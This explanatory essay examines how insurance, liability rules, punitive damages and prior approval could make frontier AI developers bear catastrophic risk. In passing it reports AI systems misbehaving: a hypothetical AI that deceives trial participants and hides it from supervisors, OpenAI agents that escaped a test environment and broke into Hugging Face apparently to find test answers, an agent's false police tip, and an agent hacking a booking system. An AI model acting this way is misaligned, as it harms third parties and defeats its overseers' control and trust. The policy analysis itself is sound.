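CSIS reports that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading experts on insurance law, consider fears about the insurance shortage exaggerated and expect a market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced models. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for what the paper calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout argues that the insurance would also correct for overconfidence. The developers that grow fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and they would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of it.

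Insurance mainly changes when a developer pays, since a premium is due now, while damages may come years later or never. But it makes the developer safer only if the premium depends on its conduct. Suppose a developer buys $100 billion of cover and has a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that size. A fair premium is $100 million a year. Tests that cost $30 million a year would halve the chance of an accident. If the insurer can check that the developer runs them, it can lower the premium by $50 million, which more than covers the cost of the tests. Otherwise, the premium stays the same and the developer has no reason to test. Insurance would then make the developer less careful than it would be without cover, an effect economists call moral hazard.

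*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, sets out when insurers are likely to overcome moral hazard. They do best when they cover rare catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers already put some pressure on firms to prevent ordinary product failures. Competing insurers may win customers by asking fewer questions, and none wants to pay for safety research that its rivals can use. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, preferably one that they own together. Each developer would have to buy cover from it. If a developer could use its own insurance subsidiary instead, no one outside the company would have money at stake. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

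The record of cyber insurance supports the warning about competition. CSIS describes a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had done little to improve their customers' security. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

Better information would help insurers base premiums on developers' conduct. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the CSIS report, developed the idea, and Connecticut will begin a voluntary trial of it in July 2027. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that such a verifier loses nothing if it is wrong, whereas an insurer has to pay.

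The size of the cap has become a problem. Trout wrote in 2024 that the cap should be well above what developers could pay, but that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make them more careful. Anthropic is now worth at least $1.6 trillion, so a $200 billion cap would protect it from most of what it could lose and lower the value at stake.

### A mutual insurer and a federal backstop

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed a mutual insurer for leading AI developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their safety research. They argue that ordinary lawsuits are a poor substitute because most end in settlements between lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives a precedent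 older than nuclear power, the mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The insurer encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

A mutual with only a few AI developers as members would give each a much stronger reason to watch the others than a nuclear operator has. If five developers shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would pay $20 billion, or 20% of the loss, compared with the 1% that falls on each reactor. But the developer at fault would also pay $20 billion instead of $100 billion. The mutual would reduce total risk only if the other members' inspections more than made up for this smaller penalty. Rivals that shared safety findings might also need permission under competition law.

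A related proposal would make developers share liability even if they never agree to form a mutual. Lawfare published a version modelled on the funds through which US insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor. The developer at fault would pay first, and the others would pay whatever it could not. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the intended effect is that companies would monitor one another and might form mutuals to protect themselves.

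Pooling liability raises the total value at stake. If five developers are worth $1 trillion each, victims of a $10 trillion disaster could in principle recover up to half of their losses instead of a tenth. The developer at fault could still lose no more than its own $1 trillion, so pooling would make it more careful only if the other developers pressured it. The pool might also shrink when victims needed it, because a disaster that bad would probably reduce the value of every AI company.

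CSIS wants the federal government to help cover the industry's largest losses, as it does for terrorism insurance. Under its proposal, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay beyond that. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar structure. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme but delay it until there is better data on losses.

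A federal backstop would help victims and might persuade insurers to return. It would do little to make developers careful, and if it also capped their liability, it would reduce what they stand to lose. With a fund of $30 billion, taxpayers would bear 97% of a $1 trillion loss. CSIS itself cites a warning from a group of insurers and researchers that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness. CSIS also points out that reactors are few, have known locations and answer to one regulator, while one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator.

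Investors, rather than taxpayers, could take on some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If a developer had to pay that interest, it would get a low rate only by convincing investors that its models were safe.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes punishing developers for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones, which avoids the need to collect money after a catastrophe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total.

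A jury then finds that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, which nobody could pay for. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so the court awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer can pay $2 billion, so it has to take into account a disaster that has not happened. In the share-of-harm formula, this replaces a harm far above the developer's value with a sum it can pay.

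US courts would be unlikely to allow this award today. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the actual harm. In this example they are 200 times the harm. Weil believes state courts could relax the malice or recklessness requirement themselves and that legislators could also change the rules.

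A jury would also find it very hard to estimate the risk. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the award would be $200 million, and at 2% it would be $20 billion. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but an award that could plausibly vary a hundredfold is a poor guide for a developer deciding how much to spend.

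The award must also allow for near misses that never reach a court. If only one in four such systems led to a successful lawsuit, a $2 billion award would cost the developer an expected $500 million per system, and the court would have to award $8 billion to bring that back up to $2 billion. Large awards also give developers more reason to hide near misses or avoid looking for them, because admitting a fault that would cost $10 million under ordinary law would cost $2 billion.

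Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that liability fails if a catastrophe comes without warning. Lawsuits also do little about harms with no identifiable victim, such as election interference, or about developers whose assets are abroad. They don't reward a developer for safety research that its rivals can copy, so Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies for such research.

### The liability dispute of late 2026

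Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak because few precedents establish who pays for harm done by an AI agent or how careful a developer must be.

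The administration has used orders as well as lawsuits. On October 9, after Anthropic's late disclosure about its agents, President Trump's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. A lawsuit would have done little in that case because there was hardly any damage to sue over. Kahn reports that the police treated the agent's false tip as spam and that the visa applications were too incomplete to process. An order to report shortens the delay in disclosure and makes attribution more likely, even when nobody has suffered a loss. The task force did not say what would happen to a developer that disobeyed.

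The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had a clearer victim. According to CSIS, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards off when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for shared defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its report.

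Under a negligence rule, the victim of such an attack would have to prove that the developer was careless. Supporters of strict liability want to remove that burden. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July that would make developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, including models the public can download. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could claim the whole amount from any of them.

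Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case in which responsibility is hard to assign. An Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user, the company that built the agent, the developer of the model and the firm that hosted it could all share the blame. Strict liability for the developer would make responsibility easier to assign, but Kahn warns that it could discourage companies from releasing open models and lead developers to take over their customers' businesses, since developers that must pay for their customers' mistakes may well prefer to run the services themselves.

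In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting opposing state bills on who should be responsible when AI causes a catastrophe.

The earlier example gives an idea of what these measures could achieve. In it, a $1 trillion developer expected to bear 3% of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster.

| Measure | Term it changes | Share of harm borne |
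|---|---|---|
| None | | 3% |
| A law that always makes the developer answerable | Attribution rises from 80% to 100% | 3.8% |
| Immediate reporting of incidents | Delay falls from three years to zero | 4% |
| Strict liability without a cap | Loss rises from half of the developer's value to all of it | 6% |
| All of these together | | 10% |
| Safeguards that limit the disaster to $1 trillion | Size of harm | 30% |

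Even with perfect enforcement, the developer would bear only a tenth of the largest disaster. This is the main argument for requiring approval before a developer releases a dangerous model. Refusing approval costs the developer money immediately, and it works whether or not the developer could pay for the harm. In the article Weil was answering, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treat liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until such regulation exists.

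Weil objects that regulators would have to judge a model before it had failed, while knowing less about it than its developer. The NRC can write rules that make reactors safe because engineers know how to do that, but nobody knows which rules would make a very capable AI model safe. Weil also blames strict regulation for almost stopping the growth of nuclear power. The objection is strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against a regulator that requires the developer to prove its model is safe and refuses approval if the evidence is poor.

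Weil's own proposal includes a kind of prior approval. Before releasing a model, a developer would need either insurance that increased with the model's dangerous capabilities or enough money from investors to cover the risk itself. An insurer would decide whether the evidence of safety was good enough. But an insurer can also be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages it owes. An insurer with $50 billion would lose the same amount whether a disaster did $100 billion of harm or $10 trillion, so for the largest risks it might approve a model that a careful regulator would refuse.
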